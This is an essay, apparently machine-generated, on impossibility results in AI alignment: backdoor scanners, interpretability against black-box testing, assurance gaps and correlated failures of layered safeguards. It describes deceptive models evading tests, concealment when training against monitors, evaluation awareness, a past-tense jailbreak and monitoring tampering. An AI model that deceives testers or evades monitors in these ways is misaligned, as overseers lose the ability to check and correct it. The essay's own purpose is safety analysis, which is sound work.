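# How much weight impossibility results should carry against practical alignment tools

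## What impossibility results say and what assurance requires

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated class can do a stated task under stated assumptions. Alan Turing proved the best-known one in computing in the 1930s, showing that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Researchers have since proved many such results about artificial intelligence (AI), including some about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Practical alignment tools include methods that infer people's preferences from their choices and tests that search a model for hidden faults. Developers and regulators use these tools to decide whether a system may go into use, so they need to know how much a proof against a tool should count against relying on it.

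Four families of proofs matter most here. Proofs about rewards show that the same behaviour fits many different goals, which seems to threaten learning what people want by watching what they do. Proofs about explanations show that popular methods of scoring how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output can mislead the people who read the scores, including auditors checking what a model relies on. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same, which seems to leave no reason to trust a learned model or safety filter on cases outside its training. Proofs about backdoors show that an attacker can plant hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular trigger and that no feasible test will find, which seems to threaten the inspection of models before release.

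### How the proofs are built

A typical impossibility result concerns a class of methods *M* and a set *X* of cases that satisfy its assumptions. It shows that for every method *m* in *M*, there is some case *x* in *X* on which *m* fails.

A theorem that every method fails on some case need not identify a single case that defeats them all, because each method may fail on a different one. Nor does it show that failures are common, since the theorem holds whether a method fails on one contrived input in a billion or half the time. Some theorems establish more, for instance that a method does no better than guessing, and only a theorem's wording settles which kind it is.

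The main theorem of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concerns universal checkers, programs meant to judge whether any highly expressive AGI will behave safely. It states that no such checker can be infallible (never wrong), complete (able to reach a verdict on every system) and tractable (finished in a feasible amount of computing time) all at once. It does not rule out a checker built for one narrow kind of system, which is not universal, or one that sometimes answers "don't know", which is not complete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise treats such limits as evidence against a general procedure for certifying systems in open-ended use, but accepts that some restricted systems may be easy enough to verify.

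Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) divides such a theorem into a goal, a framework in which to pursue it (such as a particular physical theory or pure mathematics), physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent those assumptions, and sometimes background beliefs that physicists have strong reasons to keep. The theorem shows that these cannot all hold together, but it does not show which one to give up. People tend to give up the goal, since nobody has achieved it yet and everything else looks well established.

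Abandoning a problem because of an impossibility result can be a mistake. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time cannot combine, except trivially, with the internal symmetries that relate one type of particle to another. Work on the problem largely stopped. Within a few years, three groups of physicists had combined the two, for other reasons and without citing the theorem, by using a more general algebra than the one it assumed. The theorem is still correct, but Coleman and Mandula had not listed the choice of algebra among their assumptions.

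### A vote about a forest

*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) gives a more everyday case. In the mid-1990s, the US Forest Service had to decide how to use parts of the Shoshone National Forest that were under consideration for an oil and gas lease. It had several candidate plans and had to involve an oil company, local industries and government units, who disagreed about them. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem seems to rule out a fair way of settling the matter. With at least two voters and three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet a short list of fairness conditions. For example, no single voter may dictate the result, and the group's preference between two plans may not depend on what anyone thinks of a third.

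Suppose the plans were no drilling, some drilling and full drilling, and that three voters ranked them like this:

- none, some, full
- some, full, none
- full, none, some

Two of the three voters prefer none to some, two prefer some to full, and two prefer full to none, so majority voting produces a cycle.

Now drop an assumption. Arrow allowed voters to hold any ranking whatever, but these plans lie along a line from least to most drilling, and the last voter's ranking is an odd one, with both extremes above the middle. If every voter has a favourite and likes the other plans less the further they lie from it on either side, then majority voting among an odd number of voters always gives a consistent order. As Freeborn and colleagues point out, the legal process did put the plans in a natural order, and the Service could count its own vote twice if it needed an odd number. (Strictly, the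 order of the plans is not enough. The voters' preferences have to follow it too.)

The Service could also ease the task. It needed a plan that the people involved would think fair enough not to keep challenging, and Arrow's theorem does not forbid that. It did not need a complete group ranking or a rule that works for every conceivable electorate. Freeborn and colleagues compare the assumptions to the dials of a combination lock, where the theorem shows that one combination fails to open it. Neither escape refutes Arrow, and each depends on a fact about the case that somebody has to check. If several voters did want all or nothing, the Service would face the original problem again.

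### The range of results

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, lists more than forty results and sorts them into five groups by type of obstacle. Deduction covers limits on what a formal system can prove or a program can decide, including Turing's. Induction covers cases where finite experience fits too many hypotheses, including the no-free-lunch theorems. Trade-offs, such as Arrow's theorem, arise when several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. Intractability covers problems that have an answer but need too much time or memory to solve. Indistinguishability covers cases where the data are the same whichever answer is true, and includes the result about rewards. The survey also separates results about formal, symbolic models from results about systems that learn from data. It does not include the proofs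 about explanations and backdoors introduced above.

The list contains somewhat fewer proofs than its length suggests. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries in their survey as having no proof, including Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it) and the claim that some AI decisions are unexplainable. They give proof sketches for the three results they add themselves. They also found that some theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a proof that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case beyond a certain level of complexity.

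The survey's term "indistinguishability" refers to what is better known as a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. If a shop with two tills records only its total takings each day, ten years of totals would not be enough to work out how much each till took on any given day. Separate receipts from each till for a single day would settle the question for that day.

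Cryptographers use a similar word for something different. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if they differ, but no feasible computation can detect the difference. Formally, for every efficient test *D* that looks at a sample and answers 0 or 1, the gap between its answers on the two sources,

|Pr[*D*(*X*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*Y*) = 1]|,

must be negligible: it must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as the length of the secret key grows. "Efficient" means that the running time of *D* grows no faster than some polynomial in that length. A good pseudorandom number generator is the standard example. A short secret seed determines everything it produces, and a computer with unlimited time could discover this by trying every seed. No realistic computer can. With the shop's tills, by contrast, unlimited computing power would be useless, because the information is not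 there to find.

How far a theorem reaches also depends on whether it concerns worst-case or average-case performance. Worst-case performance is how well a method does on the hardest case allowed, and average-case performance is how well it does across a distribution of cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The two can differ greatly. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning and allocation problems, is fast in ordinary use, but mathematicians have built inputs on which it takes exponential time. An average is less reassuring when an opponent picks the inputs, which is why, as Brcic and Yampolskiy note, safety researchers look for worst-case guarantees and model the problem as a game against an ideal adversary.

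The other distinction is between black-box and white-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe black-box access as the ability to send a system queries and observe its outputs. White-box access adds its inner workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity inside it as it runs. This lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and retrain the model to see what behavior emerges. Access is therefore part of the "class of methods" in a theorem, so a proof that no black-box test can find a fault doesn't rule out that a white-box test could.

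### Choosing a tool and judging a system

People use a tool's results to choose between tools and to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. These two uses are easy to confuse, but a limit affects each one differently, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a company buys models from outside suppliers, and one model in ten has a backdoor. Scanner A catches 70% of backdoors, scanner B catches 50%, and neither ever flags a clean model. The company should obviously buy scanner A, other things being equal. Now a model passes scanner A. The chance that it has a backdoor anyway is

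(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%.

With scanner B the figure would have been about 5.3%, compared with 3.2% for scanner A. A 3.2% risk may be acceptable for a model that sorts holiday photographs. But if the model will run part of a power grid and the operator can accept at most one chance in a thousand, it should not be deployed, even though A is the better scanner.

Now suppose that neither scanner can detect this kind of backdoor at all. A pass then carries no information, and the chance of a backdoor stays at 10% whichever scanner the company bought. Defenders of practical tools often reply to a theorem that every other method shares the limit. That is true here, and it makes the theorem a poor reason to prefer B to A, but it doesn't help the power grid operator, who was asking whether the model has a backdoor.

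### Assurance and the assurance gap

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can prove an AI system 100% safe, that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and that this leaves the question of how much is enough. Engineers in other fields discuss that question in terms of assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim about a system, strong enough for the decision that rests on it. The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard of terminology, instead defines assurance as the "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". It adds that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need.

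Assurance is always about a claim, as NIST, the US standards agency, also notes in its glossary. "The model is safe" is too vague to count as one. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, a claim must specify a property, the values it may take, the tolerable uncertainty, and the conditions and period in which the claim holds.

The assurance gap is the difference between the confidence a decision needs and the confidence the evidence supports. A famous example comes from civil aviation, where some safety-critical equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that this requirement prompted their work on the subject around 1990. They thought the usual way of meeting it "did not inspire confidence". If the equipment fails at a constant rate and the only evidence is running it without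 a failure, engineers would need about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or some 525,000 years, to be 99% confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour. With a thousand copies running side by side, this would still take 525 years.

That calculation does not use any impossibility theorem. Slow testing can create an assurance gap, and a theorem can hold where there is no gap, as with the holiday photographs. The size of the gap also depends on the acceptable failure rate, which mathematics cannot determine. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats choosing this rate as a decision about values, like setting a speed limit, that regulators should make publicly before anyone runs the tests.

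The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. In one example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense bypassed a model's safety training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) tries to grade how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can support, given the auditors' time and access.

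| Level of assurance | Time and access | What auditors still cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Usually a few weeks; black-box | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months; partial access to internals | Problems in systems they did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
| High | Several years; white-box | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
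| Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, with checks on hardware | Entirely new forms of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

A typical finding at the lowest level would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That is a valid claim that states its conditions, but it is much weaker than "the system cannot help with cyberattacks". *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments may need the highest level to verify an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards. In January 2026 it judged audits at that level infeasible.

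## The reply that every method shares the limit

The answer that every other method has the same limit, or shared-limit reply for short, helped the company to choose a scanner but did not help the power grid operator. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A theorem shows that tool A cannot guarantee some result, such as finding every hidden fault.
2. No rival tool can guarantee that result either.
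3. A shortcoming that all the options share is no reason to prefer one of them to another.
4. Therefore the theorem is no reason to prefer a rival to tool A.
5. Therefore the theorem is no objection to relying on tool A.

If the first three lines are true, the fourth follows, but the fifth does not. The fifth would follow if the developer had to rely on one of these tools, but usually a developer can also withhold the model or use it only where a failure would do little harm. Neither option depends on finding the fault, so the limit applies to neither. Both have drawbacks, which are sometimes too serious to accept, but that needs a separate argument.

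### Interpretability against black-box tests

The best-known recent version of the reply concerns interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces its outputs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. His main worry is deception. Testers can question a model and watch how it behaves, but a deceptive model would try to look honest, so its behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares questioning a model to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them, which may teach you something but is "very obviously unreliable".

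Amodei wanted a tool closer to a brain scan, one that would very likely reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Anthropic's researchers had already found more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. He was willing to bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". He did not claim that interpretability was the only method that would work.

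Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he publicly gave up this view. He called the argument for it an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who make it reject black-box tests as fallible without asking whether interpretability is any less fallible.

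Nanda thinks that interpretability has problems just as deep. Models store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, and the tools for separating them make errors and leave things out. Researchers have no ground truth to check their interpretations against. Even when they have explained the parts of a model that have a clear structure, many special cases and partly learned behaviors remain. A capable model might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools miss it. And it is much easier to show that a model contains a mechanism for deception than to show that it doesn't, because even someone who understands 99% of the model can't rule out a mechanism in the other 1%.

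This is a judgement about the state of a science and where it is heading, not a theorem, and Nanda has said he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem might achieve. But the argument has the same form. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he didn't expect anything else to either. He compared it to guaranteeing that "this human will never betray you".

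He therefore recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, need so little computation that they can run on every request and pass suspicious cases to slower checks, such as a second model that reads the first one's written reasoning. Developers can also combine the two approaches, for instance by using interpretability to stop a model from considering whether it is in a test, and then testing it in the ordinary way. Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards safety problems on existing models where it could measure its progress.

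This is an argument for line 4. Nanda doesn't argue for line 5, and he is pessimistic about safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks people can refrain from building it, use less capable AI to find better methods, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards. His portfolio would improve the odds of the last option going well, but he doesn't say it would make those odds acceptable.

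### Similar arguments elsewhere

Nanda's phrase comes from *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), a Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cow he has taken is not the cow they owned. Yet he expects the bank to give him back his own money. Alexander objects to the way Heraclitus drops his philosophy when it becomes inconvenient, not to the philosophy itself. He says he has no quarrel with a statistician who finds everything insufficiently rigorous.

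The charge of making an isolated demand for rigor is fair against someone who dismisses black-box tests for missing some deceptive models and then trusts an interpretability tool that also misses some. It would not be fair against a regulator who asks for the same failure rate whatever tools a developer has used, because that demand, though it may be too strict, doesn't single out any method.

Economists have a version of the argument too. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow, whose voting theorem appeared in the last section, argued that free markets would spend less than the ideal amount on invention and research. Harold Demsetz replied in 1969 that real markets should be compared with what real governments would do, not with an unattainable ideal, and he called Arrow's method the "nirvana" approach. His objection is a good one, and it supports line 4 for the same reason. But a company can choose not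 to release a model, whereas a society will always have some arrangement for paying for invention, whether it chose one or not.

Philosophers have studied this sort of reasoning most closely, under the name "companions in guilt". Hallvard Lillehammer's encyclopedia entry, *Companions in Guilt Strategy*, describes it as defending some claims by showing that others, which people trust more, have the same suspicious features. For instance, some philosophers doubt that there are moral facts because such facts would not be among the causes and effects we can observe. Numbers are not among them either, but few people want to give up arithmetic.

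Christopher Cowie's survey, *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, raises two questions about any such argument: whether the companion really shares the feature, and how bad it would be to give the companion up. Arithmetic does well on the second, since giving it up would be a disaster.

The shared-limit reply tends to be weak because it compares one alignment tool with another, and people who doubt the first usually doubt the second. Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, excludes comparisons like this from his definition of a companions-in-guilt argument. The companion has to be less in doubt than the thing it defends, since otherwise the comparison can just as well spread the doubt. Comparing ethics to religious claims about an all-powerful lawgiver, for example, would not help to defend ethics. Similarly, a sceptic who is told that interpretability is no less reliable than black-box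 testing can agree and distrust both. Nanda does more or less this when the question is whether either could make superintelligence safe.

A defender could compare model testing with a more respected practice, such as bridge testing. No test can show that a model is safe on untried inputs, but no test can show that a bridge is safe under untried loads either, and people drive over bridges. An example from Lillehammer shows what is wrong with this reply. If someone claims to have discovered a silvery bird with gills, it doesn't help to point out that fish have gills too, because gills are suspicious in an animal that spends its whole life in the air, even if they aren't suspicious in themselves.

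Likewise, untested cases are not much of a problem for bridges, because a sound bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty. Nothing nearly so dependable connects a model's answer to one prompt with its answer to the next. Cowie has pressed a more general complaint of this kind, which Lillehammer summarises as the charge that these arguments are "either unsound or redundant". In the bridge case, once engineers have explained why the untested loads don't matter, the explanation is doing all the work. If the same explanation held for models, we could use it directly, and if it doesn't, the comparison fails. (Cowie's own target was arguments that compare moral reasons with reasons for belief. Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, replied that these can work if both kinds of reason are instances of the same basic relation.)

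Another objection is that an argument "proves too much", because the same reasoning would establish something plainly false. Daniel Kokotajlo has raised it against one of the proofs about rewards. The objection can't refute a theorem, which is proved, but it can show that something is wrong with the advice people draw from one. Turing's theorem, for example, clearly doesn't mean that checking programs is pointless, or software companies could dismiss their testers. But the objection doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, a weakness that Cowie's survey also lists among the drawbacks of companions in guilt arguments.

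### Four questions to ask of the reply

The reply could go wrong at line 2, if the rivals don't in fact have the limit. It could go wrong between lines 4 and 5, if someone uses a comparison of tools to judge a system. How much harm the limit does also depends on how often the bad cases turn up, and on whether a second tool would catch what the first one misses. That suggests asking four questions whenever somebody makes the reply:

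- Does the theorem cover the rival tools, given the access that they have?
- Does anything select for the bad case, such as an attacker, the pressure of training, or a model that recognises tests?
- Is the decision a choice of tool or a judgement of safety?
- Do the tools fail on the same cases?

A theorem that limits one method does not necessarily limit its rivals, though people often assume it does. Suppose a model behaves well unless the user types a particular 12-character password made of letters and digits. There are about 3 × 10²¹ such passwords, so a black-box tester who tried a billion a second would need around 100,000 years to try them all. If the model were an ordinary computer program, someone who could read its code might find the password in a few minutes. The black-box tester's problem would then be a good reason to prefer reading the code, whatever the defects of that method.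 Inspecting a neural network is much harder, and a later section describes backdoors that cryptography can hide even from people who have the weights, but proving that requires a separate theorem.

The same point gives Amodei an answer to Nanda. Amodei's complaint about behavioural tests went beyond their mistakes. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers to every question the testers ask, studying those answers can't distinguish them. But if the models would behave differently on some other question, they must differ inside, so white-box access supplies evidence that black-box access lacks. Nanda's point still stands, because evidence is of limited use to people who can't yet read it. The shared limit therefore reflects present skill and could change, whereas no amount of skill would help someone who has only the answers.

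A rival method can also avoid a theorem's limit by doing a different task. For example, a company can block a model's access to the payroll system even if it can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

### When something looks for the bad case

Many impossibility results concern the worst case, and people plan for the worst for several reasons. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that these reasons are easy to confuse. One is that an opponent is trying to bring about the worst outcome. Another is that most of the possible outcomes are bad, so a bad one will probably occur even without an opponent.

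People may also have reasons to work on the worst case without thinking it likely. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, because a system that is secure under that assumption will also be secure in easier conditions. A researcher may concentrate on the scenarios where extra work is most likely to change the outcome. A project with many small risks may need to deal with all of them. If a hundred independent mishaps each have a 0.5% chance of ruining it, the chance that at least one does is about 39%.

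Cryptographers' assumptions are a reason to do research, but they don't show how often anyone reads a company's messages. Whether a worst-case theorem matters to a particular deployment depends on whether the bad cases are common or something will seek them out. If a model fails disastrously on one input in a billion and receives a million random inputs a day, it will fail about once every three years on average. An attacker who knows which input to send can make it fail on the first day.

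Training is a more complicated case. Shlegeris notes that the ordinary training process is not an attempt to get a dangerous model past its developers. The important question there is how common dangerous models are among those that training might produce, and proving that one could exist does little to answer it. But a model with aims of its own may look for weaknesses in the checks on it, and removing nine of its ten ways past them would then achieve little.

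Developers can also create selection by accident. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong favours models that behave well, but also models that hide their misbehaviour from that monitor. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites experiments in which training against monitors of a model's written reasoning encouraged concealment. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. In a 2026 experiment that Großmann also cites, models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A tool that looks only at behaviour during tests would overrate such a model.

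Even excellent results can therefore be hard to interpret. In one experiment, Nanda and his colleagues found that a probe recognised harmful requests about 99.9% of the time, even when jailbreaks got the model to comply. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people would be more impressed by this than they should be. Attackers had spent a lot of effort getting round models' refusals but had hardly had a chance to try getting round probes.

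Großmann argues that worst-case results are appropriate when people ask for general guarantees, because such a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. This seems right, and it means that a developer can avoid the theorem by claiming less. For example, a worst-case theorem doesn't contradict the claim that "this model fails on fewer than one request in a million of the kind our customers send," though that claim may still be false.

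Großmann answers that even very rare failures can add up. A popular system may get a billion requests a day, so one failure per million requests would mean a thousand failures a day. He adds that systems that copied themselves could spread a fault, and that competition may favour systems that get results over systems that behave well. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on the kind of failure. A thousand clumsy translations a day would be tolerable, unlike a thousand leaked medical records. The argument is also about average failure rates, so it would hold even if nobody had proved any of the theorems.

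### A hundred candidate models

The scanners in the earlier example worked one at a time, but a developer can also use several tools together. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Ninety are safe, eight have faults that the available tools can detect, and two have faults that no tool can detect. Each tool catches 80% of the detectable faults, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm.

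After one tool, 90 safe models pass, along with an average of 1.6 of the eight detectable bad ones and both of the others. The chance that a passing model is bad is therefore

(8 × 0.2 + 2) / (90 + 8 × 0.2 + 2) = 3.6 / 93.6 ≈ 3.8%.

That is much better than the 10% the developer started with. A second tool lowers the chance to 2.5%, and a third to 2.2%. But it can never fall below 2/92, or about 2.2%, because the two undetectable models always pass. Those two models are the tools' shared blind spot, the set of bad cases that every tool in use would pass.

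The developer may not know about the blind spot. Each tool catches an average of 6.4 of the ten bad models, so the developer might naturally assume that each new tool has a 64% chance of catching any remaining bad model. That assumption would give very different answers.

| Tools passed | Actual chance that the model is bad | Chance if every fault were equally easy to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
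| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.0004% |

With one tool the mistake makes no difference. With three, the developer underestimates the risk by a factor of more than four, and with ten by a factor of about five thousand. If the developer's limit were 1%, it would approve a model after three tools, even though the correctly calculated risk would stay above the limit however many tools it used.

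Now suppose the developer is choosing a first tool, and the alternative catches only half of the detectable faults. On average, that tool would let through 4 + 2 = 6 bad models, while the original would let through 1.6 + 2 = 3.6, which is 2.4 fewer. Both totals include the two undetectable models, so the difference would still be 2.4 if there were none of them, or twenty. The shared-limit reply therefore works when the question is which tool to choose.

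They don't cancel when the question is whether a model is safe. Without the two undetectable models, the chance that a model is bad after passing three tools would be about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the true figure. Yet the tools would find the same faults in either case, so the developer can't tell from the results which case it is in.

Looking at how often the tools agree doesn't help either. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The developer could try the same thing with faults. On average, each of two tools would find 6.4 bad models, and 5.12 of these would be the same, which gives an estimate of 6.4 × 6.4 / 5.12 = 8 when there are actually ten. The method counts only the faults that the tools can catch, so the developer would have to estimate the rest from other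 evidence, such as experiments with planted faults or failures discovered after release.

### Tools that fail together

Engineers in dangerous industries usually use several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. This approach is called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much it depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be better.

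Dung and Mai then ask which of seven alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. The techniques that are easiest to use today do worst, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a stronger model on a weaker one's judgements. All three could fail if a model learned to deceive early in training, or if judging its work turned out to be about as hard as doing it. Human feedback could also fail once a model far surpassed the people judging it, and the other two could fail if capabilities jumped from one generation of models to the next. Techniques with fewer of these weaknesses, such as building a system that answers questions but has no goals, would probably perform much worse.

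The most promising pair they find is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns associated with concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters colluded, while representation engineering might withstand collusion but could fail against a deceptive model. Both still depend on models applying what they learn in training to new situations.

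Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it relies on reasoning rather than measurement. They knew of no highly capable general system trained through debate. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, the tools people most often defend with the shared-limit reply.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study that tested seven jailbreak defences on one model against one attacker who adapted to them. The defences included text filters, a safety classifier and two probes. The researchers could compare fifteen pairs, and failures were positively correlated in every one. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 means unrelated failures and 1 means identical ones. The defences also failed together more often than expected from their separate failure rates.

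Defences can have correlations of that size without sharing a design flaw. In the example of the hundred models, the tools worked independently on every detectable fault. Among the bad models, the correlation between any two tools' misses is still about 0.44, only because some faults are harder to find than others.

The evidence fits this fairly well. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model accounted for 71% of the association between defences. The expected main cause was that every defence was wrapped around the same model. The study couldn't rule that out because it never changed the model while keeping the defences fixed. Its matched test prompts and shared automatic grader may also have contributed.

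The cause of joint failures matters little when judging safety, because the failures happen either way, but it matters more when deciding what to add next. If the defences fail together because they share a model, the developer should look for a defence that doesn't depend on it. If they fail together because some cases are harder, the developer needs a defence that is good at those cases, and using a different supplier may not be enough. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found correlated errors even between AI judges from different companies.

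The problem may get worse as AI systems take over more of the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI model writes, another reviews and a third attacks to find weaknesses. If all three come from similar training, the reviewer and the attacker may overlook the flaws that the writer tends to introduce. The paper cites research on many pairs of models, which found that more capable models had more strongly correlated errors and that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them.

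A tool that catches different faults can therefore be worth adding even if it catches few overall. If the developer in the hundred-model example has already used two ordinary tools, an average of 2.32 bad models remain. A third ordinary tool would remove about 0.26 of them. A different kind of tool might catch none of the eight detectable faults but have a 50% chance of catching each of the other two. On its own, it would catch only 10% of bad models, compared with 64% for an ordinary tool. As the third tool, however, it would remove one bad model on average and reduce the risk from 2.5% to 1.4%. Dung and Mai similarly think that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail when the others do.

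This is also the strongest argument for Nanda's portfolio. He thinks interpretability is worth including, even if it misses a lot, as long as it catches some things that other methods don't. But defenders of practical tools have to be careful about which limit they say the methods share. If every method misses something, that is no reason to reject any one of them in particular, and a portfolio may still work well, but adding more methods is nearly useless if they all miss the same things.

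## Proofs that behaviour does not determine goals

Alignment tools often miss the same things because they rely on the same evidence. Much alignment work relies on behaviour. Developers watch what people do to infer what those people want, and what a model does to infer whether it is safe. Proofs that different goals can produce identical behaviour cast doubt on both inferences.

The usual method for the first is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's policy and works back to the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is useful when nobody can write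 the reward down. A chess program can be given 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but there is no such formula for cleaning a table. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

A program that copied drivers might also suggest sensible routes on an ordinary day, but knowing what people want matters more when circumstances change. Denmark, for example, had taxed new cars heavily for so long that economists had few past changes to learn from. Rawat and Rust describe how a group of economists instead used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they wanted, then worked out what they would do under other taxes. The group found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens,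 raise more revenue and cut emissions. A mistaken account of what owners wanted could have fitted the old data just as well and led the group to the wrong conclusions about all of these effects.

### One choice, three explanations

To infer what people want, an observer needs some idea of how good they are at getting it. Most methods assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't learn both people's goals and their mistakes from behaviour alone.

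Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's competence, biases and bad habits. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

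Suppose a diner always picks cake over salad. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a taste for cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with a taste for salad | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Follows a rule, with no tastes | 0 | 0 | Always takes cake |

All three explanations predict cake every time, so watching another thousand lunches would not show which is true. But an AI system that serves the diner's tastes should bring cake if the first is true and salad if the second is. If the third is true, the choice makes no difference. Watching the diner in new places wouldn't help either, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the diner would do in every possible situation.

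The cost of a wrong guess can be high. If rewards run from −1 to 1, and the system serves cake to someone who gives cake −1 and salad 1, the diner ends up 2 points worse off than with the best choice. This shortfall is the system's regret, and 2 is the largest possible. Tossing a coin would limit the expected regret to 1, whichever food the diner prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows that no policy can guarantee better than half the maximum:

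max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

The bound is a worst case over all reward functions, including many that no human has ever had. It is therefore alarming only if nothing rules those functions out.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most people would reject the salad explanation at once. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and this settles many similar problems. But Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to infer goals from behaviour.

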